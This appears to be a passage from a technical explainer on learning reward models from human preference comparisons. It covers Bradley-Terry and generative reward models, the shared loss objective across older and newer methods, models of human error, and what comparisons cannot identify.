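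Most of the answers compared for InstructGPT came from models trained only to imitate human-written answers, and a minority came from policies already trained with PPO. The reward model was therefore trained mainly on a different kind of answer from the kind it later scored.

### What still uses the Bradley–Terry loss?

Most preference training of language models still uses Bradley–Terry reward models, according to the September 2026 version of Lambert's textbook. The usual design has changed little since 2019. A language model reads the prompt and answer, and a linear layer turns its representation of the last token into a score. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which proposes an alternative, also describes these single-score models as the standard in RLHF. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives their sizes as 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

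The amount of data has grown far more than the design has changed. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million comparisons, about 400 times as many as Stiennon's group had. They used only the Bradley–Terry loss. The comparisons came from public collections. People checked a small part of them, language models guided by those human judgements labelled more, and an automatic procedure filtered the rest. One of the 8-billion-parameter models averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also found that, in an older family of 27-billion-parameter models, versions with modified losses did worse on average than the original. Improving the data seems to have helped more than changing the loss, at least for these models.

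*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the seven benchmarks. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Some prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers. For these, the gap in score between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scoring correct ones. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model came first overall with 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5% overall but beat the Skywork model on mathematics, by 89.8% to 77.6%. General models have improved greatly since 2025, so these results may understate how well today's general models judge answers.

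A reward model's high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good training either. Malik and colleagues found that results can get much worse if the reward model and the policy come from different base models.

#### Models that write a judgement first

A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving a verdict. *RRC* (2026) treats generative reward models and those that output a single score as the two mainstream types. *RightDiff* (2026) also distinguishes generative reward models from general language models that act as judges without special training.

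*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters that NVIDIA uses. The model takes a conversation and two possible answers, writes an assessment of each answer's strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. During training, it compares every pair of the policy's answers to a prompt. For 16 answers, that would be 120 written comparisons, while a model that gives each answer a single score would process each answer once.

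Human comparisons can train such a model without the Bradley–Terry loss. *IRPM* (2026) describes earlier methods in which the model reasons about two texts and picks the better one, and reinforcement learning rewards it for matching the recorded preference. These methods use no formula linking the probability of a choice to a difference in scores. *IRPM* keeps the Bradley–Terry approach but adapts it to a generative model that judges one answer at a time, which avoids comparing every pair. It samples several judgements of the preferred answer and several of the rejected one, and trains the model by comparing the two groups.

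The evidence on which type works better is mixed. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative models performed better on unfamiliar material than Bradley–Terry models did, reducing the risk of reward hacking. Lambert writes that generative models tend to do worse on reward model benchmarks. Model size may explain part of the disagreement. In tests reported in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), single-score models were better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little when scaled to 70 billion. Generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

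Generative models may not get their advantage from written reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used judges with 4 billion parameters to train policies, then rated the policies by Elo. Among judges trained for the task, those that gave only a verdict produced a higher peak rating (961) than those that reasoned first (803). Among judges without that training, those that reasoned first produced the higher peak.

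#### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, language models can be trained without comparisons or a learned reward. A program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution, or run code to see whether it passes tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the result directly as the reward, much as the thermostat earned a point for the right temperature. Lambert treats it as a separate stage of training alongside RLHF. Liu and colleagues note that simple rules often can't capture complex human preferences, so this method can't replace reward models everywhere.

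Some reward models learn from correctness instead of preference. An outcome reward model estimates, at every token, the probability that the answer will be correct. It is trained on single answers marked right or wrong, so the Bradley–Terry formula, which compares pairs, doesn't apply. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. The 2017 network also scored parts of the behaviour separately, but it had to infer those scores from judgements of the whole, whereas a process reward model learns them from a label on each step.

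Developers can still use correctness labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. Lambert points out that pairing a correct answer with an incorrect answer to the same problem, and training on the difference in scores, produces an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses a version of the same loss.

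## What is mathematically the same in the two approaches?

The INRIA and Darmstadt methods used several losses, while the neural method of 2017 and most reward models since have used the logistic loss. Nearly all of these losses depend on the utility difference, so one objective can describe both the older and newer methods.

### One objective for both

Let $\tau_i^+$ be the winner of comparison $i$ and $\tau_i^-$ the loser. They can be whole trajectories, short clips or written answers. Their utility difference is

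$$d_i = U(\tau_i^+) - U(\tau_i^-),$$

and most of the methods solve a problem of the form

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_i \ell(d_i) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

$\theta$ contains the adjustable parameters of $U$, which are either the weights of a weighted sum or all the weights of a neural network. The loss $\ell$ is computed from each difference and is high when the loser outscores the winner. The last term penalises large parameters, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

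INRIA's ranking SVM looks different because it has constraints and slack variables. But each slack variable only has to make up the shortfall from a one-point lead, so its smallest possible value is $\max(0, 1 - d_i)$. Putting this into the problem that Akrour and colleagues solved gives

$$\min_\theta\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - d_i).$$

Dividing by $C$ gives the common form with $\lambda = 1/(2C)$. The function $\max(0, 1-d)$ is the hinge loss.

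Darmstadt's Bayesian estimator has the same kind of penalty as the ranking SVM. The negative logarithm of its posterior is a sum of one loss per answer plus $\lVert\theta\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which comes from the normal prior on the weights, and the most probable weights minimise this total. Christiano and colleagues also penalised the squared size of their network's weights. Darmstadt's linear program instead limits each weight to between −1 and 1.

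### Christiano's loss with a linear score

When a person picks one of two clips, the 2017 loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-d_i})$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the clips' summed scores. Suppose a weighted sum of features, $\hat r(o,a) = \theta^\top\phi(o,a)$, replaces the neural network. The score of a clip $\sigma$ is then

$$\sum_t \theta^\top\phi(o_t,a_t) = \theta^\top \sum_t \phi(o_t,a_t) = \theta^\top\psi(\sigma),$$

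where $\psi(\sigma)$ is the sum of the clip's features. With $x_i = \psi(\sigma_i^+) - \psi(\sigma_i^-)$, the utility difference is $d_i = \theta^\top x_i$, and the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_i \ln\left(1 + e^{-\theta^\top x_i}\right) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers. Here the numbers are the feature differences, and the outcome is which clip won. Logistic regression usually adds a constant to the weighted sum, but it is left out here because it would favour whichever clip came first. A tie counts as half a win for each clip. The only part of the 2017 loss that doesn't match logistic regression is the 10% allowance for random answers, which changes the shape of the curve that turns score differences into probabilities.

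*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses the same formula to analyse the training of InstructGPT's reward model. It first treats each answer as a single action, then extends the formula to trajectories by adding up the features of the steps.

The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues also includes the formula, in the "sigmoid" row of its table of losses for linear utilities. There, the probability of an answer is $1/(1 + e^{-m d})$, where $m$ sets the steepness; Christiano's group used $m = 1$. Wirth's thesis from the same year also kept only this logistic term. So by 2017, researchers at Darmstadt and at OpenAI and DeepMind were using the same formula for the probability of an answer. Wirth used it to estimate a distribution over the weights of a linear utility, while Christiano's group used it to train neural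 networks.

In the cleaning robot example, logistic regression learns from the differences in features between runs. The owner preferred run A (6 square metres, no collisions) to run B (10 square metres, four collisions), so $x_1 = (-4, -4)$. The owner also preferred run C (9 square metres, one collision) to run A, so $x_2 = (3, 1)$. Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing the weights in small steps. Each step adds a small multiple of each $x_i$ to the weights, proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the owner's choice in that comparison.

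If both weights start at zero, both strengths are ½, and the combined push is

$$\tfrac12(-4,-4) + \tfrac12(3,1) = (-0.5,\,-1.5).$$

The first step therefore gives cleaning a negative weight and ranks run C below run A, contradicting the owner's second answer. The comparison of A and B affects the weights more at this step because those two runs differ more than C and A do. As the predicted probability that A beats B rises, that effect shrinks, and the other comparison makes the weight on cleaning positive.

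Researchers still fit linear rewards this way. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) applies the Bradley–Terry objective to records of medical treatment. It treats trajectories of experts and stable patients as preferred to those of patients who went into shock or deteriorated towards it. The preferences come from recorded outcomes, so nobody has to compare trajectories in pairs.

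### The losses side by side

The survey's table also includes losses from outside the INRIA, Darmstadt and OpenAI–DeepMind groups. Sugiyama and colleagues used the 0–1 loss in 2012. In 2015, Kupcsik and colleagues used the probit model, which replaces the logistic function with $\Phi(d)$, the probability that a number drawn from a standard normal distribution is below $d$. The table below gives the loss for one answer when the winner leads by 2 points, trails by 2 or trails by 10. The probit row uses a spread of one, and the combined row assumes ten answers and a steepness of one.

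| Loss | Formula | $d = 2$ | $d = -2$ | $d = -10$ | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-d)$ | 0 | 3 | 11 | INRIA's ranking SVM |
| Piecewise linear | $-d$ if $d > 0$, otherwise $-2d$ | −2 | 4 | 20 | Darmstadt's linear program |
| Probit | $-\ln\Phi(d)$ | 0.02 | 3.78 | 53.2 | Kupcsik's method |
| Logistic | $\ln(1+e^{-d})$ | 0.13 | 2.13 | 10.0 | The neural method of 2017 |
| 0–1 | 0 if $d > 0$, otherwise 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Sugiyama's method |
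| Combined | $-\ln\left(\tfrac{9}{10}\mathbb{1}(d>0) + \tfrac{1}{10}\cdot\tfrac{1}{1+e^{-d}}\right)$ | 0.01 | 4.43 | 12.3 | Darmstadt's Bayesian estimator |

The survey prints the inequality in its 0–1 row backwards, as $d < 0$, which would give violated answers the higher likelihood. The 2016 paper by Wirth and colleagues has $d > 0$.

The sizes of the numbers in different rows aren't directly comparable, because multiplying a loss by a constant only changes its balance with the penalty. The slope is more informative because it determines how strongly a comparison affects the weights. The hinge loss has a slope of −1 until the winner leads by one point and is flat after that, so an answer that the weights satisfy by 2 points has no influence. The logistic loss never becomes flat. Its slope is −0.12 when the winner leads by 2 points, −0.88 when it trails by 2 and almost −1 when it trails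 by 10. The two losses are therefore nearly parallel lines for badly violated answers, and they differ mainly for close comparisons and for answers that the weights already satisfy.

The probit loss rises roughly with the square of the difference, so one badly violated answer can dominate the fit. The piecewise linear loss keeps falling at the same rate however large the difference in favour of the preferred behaviour becomes. The 0–1 loss is the same at a difference of −2 as at −10, so its slope there is zero and gradient descent cannot use it to improve the fit.

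For violated answers, the combined loss is the logistic loss plus $\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of answers. With 10 answers, the added term is $\ln 10$, or 2.30. The combined loss is then almost flat for satisfied answers and jumps from 0.05 to 3.00 where the two behaviours' scores are equal.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats reward learning as classification, where the sign of the utility difference predicts the winner. It shows that several methods for training a language model directly on comparisons differ only in the loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the logistic loss, and SLiC uses the hinge loss, as INRIA did in 2011. IPO uses the squared loss $(d-1)^2$, which also penalises a winner for being more than one point ahead. In these methods, an answer's score depends on how much more likely it is under the model being trained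 than under the original model.

Tang and colleagues found that the different losses gave similar results on a summarisation task after tuning. This suggests that the exact shape of the loss matters less than its tuning, at least when the comparisons train the policy directly. Some newer losses combine features of the older ones. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) gives the formula for SimPO, which subtracts a fixed margin from the difference before applying the logistic loss.

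### Adding up the steps

For sequences of actions, the linear and neural methods share another assumption, that the score of a trajectory is the sum of its steps' scores:

$$U(\tau) = \sum_t U(s_t, a_t).$$

INRIA's early features were shares of time, so its utility was an average over the steps. Since every demonstration in an experiment lasted equally long, a sum over the steps would have ranked them in the same order. When lengths differ, the average and the sum can rank demonstrations differently. A robot that spends 10 of 20 steps in a good state has a higher average than one that spends 15 of 40 steps there, but a lower sum.

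The assumption doesn't require each step's score to be linear in the raw measurements. In Reacher, one of the 2017 tasks, a simulated arm had to keep its tip close to a target. Christiano and colleagues told raters that being near for a while and far for a while was worse than staying at an intermediate distance. Suppose the arm is at distance 0 for one step and distance 2 for the next in one clip, and stays at distance 1 for both steps in another. If each step scores minus the distance, both clips total −2. If each step scores minus the squared distance, the totals are −4 and −2, so the steadier clip scores higher, as the instructions require. A neural network can learn this nonlinear score, and a weighted sum can represent it if squared distance is one of the features.

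Some preferences don't fit any score of this kind. Suppose the cleaning robot has time to clean two rooms, or one room twice. Its owner prefers a run that cleans the kitchen and the hall to a run that cleans either room twice. If cleaning the kitchen scores $k$ and cleaning the hall scores $h$, preferring the mixed run to cleaning the kitchen twice requires $k + h > 2k$, so $h > k$. Preferring it to cleaning the hall twice requires $k + h > 2h$, so $k > h$. These can't both be true, whether $k$ and $h$ come from a weighted sum or a neural network.

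The contradiction disappears if the state records which rooms are already clean, because cleaning the kitchen a second time can then score less. Wirth and colleagues warn that the assumption easily fails when the expert knows more about the situation than the state contains. Christiano's group gave its Atari reward model the last four frames and suggested a network with memory for cases where the score depends on the whole history. Reward models that assign a single score to a written answer don't need the assumption.

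### A reward network is a linear utility on learned features

The Atari reward model ended with a layer of 64 units and a single output. The output is a weighted sum of the 64 numbers from that layer, plus a constant:

$$\hat r(o,a) = w^\top h(o,a) + b.$$

When the model compares two clips of equal length, the constants cancel, and the utility difference is

$$d_i = w^\top\left(\sum_t h(o_t^+,a_t^+) - \sum_t h(o_t^-,a_t^-)\right).$$

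This is a linear utility with $h$ in place of the chosen features $\phi$. The usual reward model for text has the same form. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) describes it as a linear score layer on top of a language model.

Training a reward network also changes $h$, so the expert's answers determine both the features and their weights, whereas in the older methods they determined only the weights.

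One can train only the last layer, as Zhu and colleagues assume in their theory. Their features come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. They note that InstructGPT's training also changed the features, and that they keep the features fixed to simplify the analysis. A frozen language model would have given the researchers at INRIA and Darmstadt a new source of features, but the same learning problem.

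How well such a model generalises depends on its features. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares an explicit reward model, which adds a linear score layer to a language model, with an implicit one, which uses the language model's own probabilities as DPO does. The paper analyses one-token answers, where training either model becomes logistic regression and both learn to get every training comparison right. But the implicit model has separate weights for each possible token, so training doesn't change the weights of a token that never appeared as an answer. The explicit model can generalise to such a token if the token's internal representation resembles that of one seen in training. In the grid world, where each cell had its own feature, INRIA's robot had the same difficulty as the implicit model.

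As in the cleaning example, some comparisons change a reward network's weights more than others. The size of the update to the last layer is proportional to the distance between the two answers' representations. According to *When Distance Distracts*, this systematically under-trains the model on pairs of answers that it has trouble telling apart.

### What learning the features costs

With fixed features, the hinge, piecewise linear, probit and logistic losses are convex in the weights. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Because these losses are convex, gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global, and adding the squared penalty leaves exactly one solution. The 0–1 and combined losses aren't convex because they jump at zero.

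Once training also changes the features, the problem is no longer convex, even for a small network. Let $U = b\,a\,x$, where $x$ is a single measurement, $a$ is the weight in the first layer and $b$ is the weight in the last. If the winner's $x$ is one unit higher than the loser's, the logistic loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-ab})$. The weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give a loss of 0.02. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the loss is 0.69, so it isn't convex, because a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

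Wirth and colleagues describe the 2017 utility as "not linear in the features, but convex", and conclude that a gradient can be computed. Their conclusion is right, but computing a gradient requires a function to be smooth enough, not convex. The utility isn't generally convex in its inputs. For example, a score that peaks when a pendulum is upright curves downward around that peak. The loss isn't convex in the weights either, as the small network shows. The remark would be correct if it referred to the logistic loss, which is convex as a function of the utility difference.

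Two networks that start with different random weights can learn different scores from the same answers, while two runs of penalised logistic regression on the same fixed features end with the same weights if they run long enough.

### When logistic regression finds the ranking SVM's answer

The ranking SVM looks for the weights that separate winners from losers by the widest margin. The logistic loss has no margin term, but gradient descent on it can lead to the same solution. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) for linear scores when the data are linearly separable, meaning that at least one set of weights satisfies every answer.

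On separable data, the logistic loss without a penalty has no minimum at any finite weights. Doubling a set of weights that satisfies every answer doubles every lead, which lowers the loss, so gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit. After $t$ steps they are

$$\theta(t) = \hat\theta \ln t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \lVert\theta\rVert^2 \;\text{ subject to } d_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

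The vector $\hat\theta$ is the ranking SVM's solution without slack variables. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\ln t$, if at all, so the direction of the weights approaches that of $\hat\theta$. This happens from any starting point if the steps are small enough.

The reason is that the push from a satisfied answer shrinks exponentially as the winner's lead grows. An answer with a lead of 10 points pushes about $e^2$, or 7.4, times as hard as one with a lead of 12. As the weights grow, so do the gaps between the leads, until only the comparisons with the smallest leads have any noticeable effect. These comparisons also determine the widest margin.

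The convergence is very slow. For the cleaning robot, the ranking SVM gives a collision penalty of 1.40 square metres. Logistic regression, with weights that start at zero and a step size of 0.1, gives about 1.44 after 1,000 steps, 1.42 after 100,000 and 1.41 after 10 million. Between 1,000 and 10 million steps, the loss falls from about 0.01 to about 0.000001. Soudry and colleagues show that after $t$ steps the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, but the error in the direction of the weights typically shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$.

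The two methods are therefore closely related, but only under several conditions. The data have to be separable, which was likely in the older experiments because they had many more features than answers. The data are not separable if two people give opposite answers about the same pair, which can easily happen among thousands of human judgements.

The result also requires training without a penalty on the weights. With a penalty, the weights stop growing before they reach the SVM's direction. If the cleaning robot's ranking SVM used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss, the collision penalty would be 1.97 square metres with $C = 1$ and 1.45 with $C = 100$, the two values of $C$ that INRIA used. The hinge loss gives 1.40 in both cases. With the logistic loss, the collision penalty approaches 1.40 as the penalty on the weights approaches zero.

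The 2017 method had such a penalty, and its allowance for random answers breaks another condition. The proof requires badly violated answers to keep affecting the weights, but with the allowance their effect shrinks to almost nothing. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that gradient descent doesn't reach the widest margin if the loss for satisfied answers approaches zero too slowly as the lead grows, but the logistic loss approaches zero fast enough.

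The training algorithm can also change the outcome. In experiments by Soudry's group, gradient descent with momentum still approached the widest margin, but Adam, an algorithm often used to train neural networks, did not.

For reward networks, the theorem applies directly only if the features stop changing and the last layer can separate the answers. According to *Position* (2026), later work extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. In that extension, the margin is measured relative to the size of all the network's weights, so the solution needn't match that of a ranking SVM on fixed features. Large language models are not exactly homogeneous, and a reward model trained for only one pass over its data may stop far from any such limit.

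As the weights grow, the loss on data held back from training can rise even while the model makes fewer mistakes, so it can mislead someone deciding when to stop training. Soudry's group trained an image classifier without a weight penalty and tested it on held-back images. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the training data, its loss on these images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The larger weights had increased the loss on the remaining mistakes. Christiano's group used the loss on held-back answers to set its weight penalty. If the aim is only to rank behaviour correctly, the share of held-back answers that the model predicts correctly is a better guide than the loss.

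## What did each approach assume about human error, and what do the learned numbers mean?

Each formula for the probability of an answer includes an assumption about when people make mistakes. Let $d$ be the score of one behaviour minus the score of the other. In all the models below, people make more mistakes when $d$ is close to zero, but the models differ in how often people get an easy comparison wrong.

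### Four models of error

Louis Thurstone published the Gaussian model in 1927. It assumes that a person perceives the value of each behaviour with a normally distributed error and picks the one that seems better. The probability of choosing the first behaviour is $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the error in the perceived difference. Wilson's group assumed this kind of error in 2012.

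Under the Luce–Shepard choice rule, which comes from psychology, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the option's value. If that value is $e^{\beta U}$, the probability is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model. At $\beta = 0$ the person answers at random, and as $\beta$ grows the answers approach perfect reliability. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the same formula follows if the errors in perceived value have a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve.

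In INRIA's 2014 method, people make mistakes only within a margin $\delta$:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d \le -\delta \\ \tfrac12 + \tfrac{d}{2\delta} & \text{if } -\delta < d < \delta \\ 1 & \text{if } d \ge \delta. \end{cases}$$

Akrour and colleagues expected trouble early in training, when all the robot's attempts are equally bad, and late in training, when they are all good. In both cases $d$ is small. Nobody knows $\delta$ in advance, so the algorithm treats it as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a limit $M$, separately for each answer. Averaging over these values gives

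$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac12 + \frac{d}{2M}\left(1 + \ln\frac{M}{|d|}\right) \quad\text{for } 0 < |d| < M.$$

A separate $\delta$ for each answer also allows for an expert who changes their mind, or for several experts taking turns. With a single $\delta$, one very large mistake would make the expert look unreliable on every question.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow the Luce–Shepard rule:

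$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = 0.9 \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}} + 0.05.$$

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, on the grounds that they have a constant chance of making an error even when one clip is far better than the other. A random answer is right half the time, so the modelled error rate never falls below 5%.

The table gives the chance that a person picks the lower-scoring behaviour. With the values of $\sigma$ and $M$ used here, the first three models give the same chance when the scores differ by 2 points.

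| Model | 0.5 points apart | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 1.7$ | 38% | 12% | 0.2% | 2 in a billion |
| Luce–Shepard, $\beta = 1$ | 38% | 12% | 0.7% | 1 in 22,000 |
| INRIA 2014, $M = 5$ | 33% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% random answers | 39% | 16% | 5.6% | 5.0% |

For close comparisons, the choice of model hardly matters. For easy ones, the predicted error rate ranges from zero to one in twenty.

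### What one bad answer can do

If a rater clicks the wrong button and the recorded winner scores 10 points below the loser, the plain logistic loss is 10.0. With the 10% allowance, the reward model gives the answer a probability of just over 0.05, so the loss is about $-\ln 0.05$, or 3.0, which is the upper limit for any single answer.

The allowance also reduces the answer's influence on training. Raising $d$ by a small amount lowers the plain loss by almost the same amount, but it lowers the loss with the allowance by only 0.0008 times that amount, so the answer has almost no effect on training. An answer that contradicts the scores by 2 points keeps about two thirds of its usual influence (0.60 instead of 0.88). The drawback is that the allowance also reduces the influence of correct answers that expose serious errors in the reward model, because the formula can't distinguish them from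 slips.

INRIA's model, by contrast, assigns zero probability to any set of weights under which the winner trails by more than $M$, and later answers can't raise it. $M$ therefore has to be large enough to cover the worst mistake the expert might make. It has the same units as the utility, which makes it easier to choose than $\sigma$ or $\beta$. For trajectories described by shares of time, Akrour and colleagues suggest $M = \sqrt2/2$, which rules out mistakes only when the difference in utility is more than half the largest possible difference.

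Errors can harm learning in practice. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of the 2017 method and a newer method, PEBBLE, on simulated walking and manipulation tasks, using answers from programs that imitated different human weaknesses. Both methods did fairly well when the answers were correct. They often did poorly when the program flipped 10% of its answers or followed the Luce–Shepard rule with $\beta = 1$. The reward models used the plain Bradley–Terry formula, which matches the Luce–Shepard program exactly, so a correct error model doesn't make up for the information that noisy answers lose. The experiments didn't test whether the 10% allowance would have helped with the flipped answers.

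### Where the scale comes from

Suppose 100 owners compare two runs of the cleaning robot, and 88 prefer run A to run B. The Bradley–Terry model fits these answers best when A scores $\ln(88/12)$, or about 2, points more than B. If 62 of the owners also prefer run C to run A, C scores about 0.5 points more than A. The model then predicts that about 92 owners would prefer C to B, which someone could check by asking them. Each additional point multiplies the odds that a run is preferred by $e$, or about 2.7.

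The scale therefore measures how consistently people choose one behaviour over another, which may not match how much the difference matters to them. If two runs are identical except that one cleaned half a square metre more floor, and 99 of the 100 owners prefer the cleaner run, the model puts them 4.6 points apart. That is more than twice the gap between A and B, even if every owner cares far more about the four collisions in run B than about half a square metre of floor.

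The ranking SVM doesn't measure strength of preference in this way. If a share $p$ of the owners prefers A to B, its average hinge loss for a gap between −1 and 1 is

$$p(1 - d) + (1 - p)(1 + d) = 1 + (1 - 2p)\,d.$$

For any majority, this is lowest at $d = 1$. So without the penalty on the weights, the SVM puts A exactly one point ahead whether 51 or 99 owners prefer it. Darmstadt's linear program counts violated answers double, so it scores the two runs equally until more than two thirds of the owners agree. Above that threshold, it separates the scores as far as the limits on the weights allow, however large the majority. In both methods, the size of the scores depends on the one-point margin, the penalty or the limits, all of which the designer chose.

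The INRIA method of 2014 uses the frequency of mistakes but sets the scale differently from Bradley–Terry. It keeps the weight vector at length one and measures the noise relative to that, while Bradley–Terry fixes the noise and lets the size of the scores vary. The gap also depends on the assumed error rate. With the 10% allowance, the same 88 answers out of 100 imply a gap of about 2.5 points instead of 2. If 95 or more owners agree, the best-fitting gap is infinite.

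The same thing happens under the plain Bradley–Terry model when nobody disagrees. The synthetic feedback in the 2017 experiments always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. If the scores reproduce every answer, the data put no upper limit on their scale, which instead depends on the penalty on the weights and the length of training. Christiano's group rescaled the scores before giving them to the agent, so the results didn't depend on the original scale. According to Sun and colleagues, Azar's group warned in 2023 that preferences without noise can cause the same kind of overfitting in direct preference optimisation.

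Human data for language models raise another difficulty, because labellers usually compare a given pair of answers only once. Sun and colleagues contrast this with public chatbot rankings, which drew on more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. Each chatbot had over 26,000 matches on average, so its strength could be estimated directly. A reward model has to infer disagreement from people's judgements of similar answers, so its scale depends on which answers the network represents as similar.

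It is also unclear whose errors the formula describes. INRIA modelled one expert who sometimes makes mistakes. In Sun and colleagues' interpretation of Bradley–Terry for language models, each labeller always gives the same answer to the same question, and the randomness comes from which labeller is asked. Under that interpretation, a small difference in scores may mean people want different things rather than that they find the choice hard.

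### What comparisons can't determine

Comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every step of equally long clips, or to every answer to the same prompt. The constant does no harm if every run is the same length. But suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points per step turns the loss into a gain, and the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues found that reward learning failed badly in such tasks unless they fixed the zero point of the scores by including steps after the end of a run, each with a reward of zero.

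Comparisons also can't separate the reward's scale from the person's reliability. Only the product $\beta d$ appears in the Luce–Shepard formula, so doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ gives the same probabilities. The reward's scale doesn't change the best policy unless the score is combined with something else, such as a KL penalty.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains undetermined even with unlimited data. One ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and change the reward to

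$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For instance, the cleaning robot could get 5 extra points for entering the kitchen and lose 5 for leaving it. Without discounting, a complete run that starts and ends outside the kitchen has the same total as before, however often the robot goes in, so comparisons of such runs can't reveal the change. But potential shaping never affects which policies are best.

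Comparisons of complete runs also leave the reward undetermined for steps the robot can't reach from its starting states. This is harmless until the surroundings change. If the owner opens a door that was always shut, the score of the room behind it depends on how the fitted function happens to extend to unfamiliar states, and earlier comparisons could not have corrected that score, however many there were.

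Skalse and colleagues prove that if people follow the Luce–Shepard rule with a known $\beta$, unlimited comparisons of all possible segments determine the reward exactly for every step that can occur. Their proof resolves the ambiguity about the constant by allowing segments of different lengths, including a single step against an empty segment. The 2017 experiments compared clips of equal length, which can't resolve it.

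Perfect answers reveal less than noisy ones because they show only the order of the segments. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can choose a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning $w$ points and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if $w$ is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who compares the outcomes perfectly ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their answers don't show which action is better. If the person instead follows the Luce–Shepard rule with $\beta = 0.1$, they prefer safety to losing 73% of the time, and they prefer winning to safety 75% of the time if $w$ is 11 and 71% if it is 9. Enough of these answers would reveal whether to take the gamble.

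Skalse and colleagues conclude that most of these ambiguities don't matter if the aim is to find the best policy for the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception when chance affects the outcome. The positive results also assume that people's errors fit the model exactly, which they don't in practice.

### Do people judge by total reward?

All four error models take $d$ as given. In the 2017 method, $d$ is the difference between two sums of rewards. Knox and colleagues object that people often judge a clip by its regret instead, meaning how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available ones.

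In their experiment, participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared clips of a delivery van moving around a 10 × 10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 for each move, depending on the road. Participants first learned these values by driving the van themselves. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

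They then measured how well each model predicted answers that it hadn't been fitted to. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, which is equivalent to assigning each actual answer a probability of 0.50. Summed reward had a loss of 0.62 (a probability of 0.54) and regret had a loss of 0.57 (a probability of 0.57), so neither model predicted individual answers well. With rewards learned from about 18 to 90 answers, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than summed reward did. With larger sets, both models nearly always succeeded. The researchers had collected some of the answers to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without those answers.

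One reply is that the mistake does little harm, because the 2017 formula then learns the optimal advantage, which also works as a reward if the fit is perfect. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* also examines imperfect fits, in which the best action in a state may score slightly above or below zero. If a loop back to an earlier state has a positive total score, the agent will go round in circles forever. If every such loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task, even when it should continue. In 1,080 simulated runs, treating the learned function as a reward and choosing the highest-scoring action gave different results in only 75. The loop totals predicted which method did better in 73 of those.

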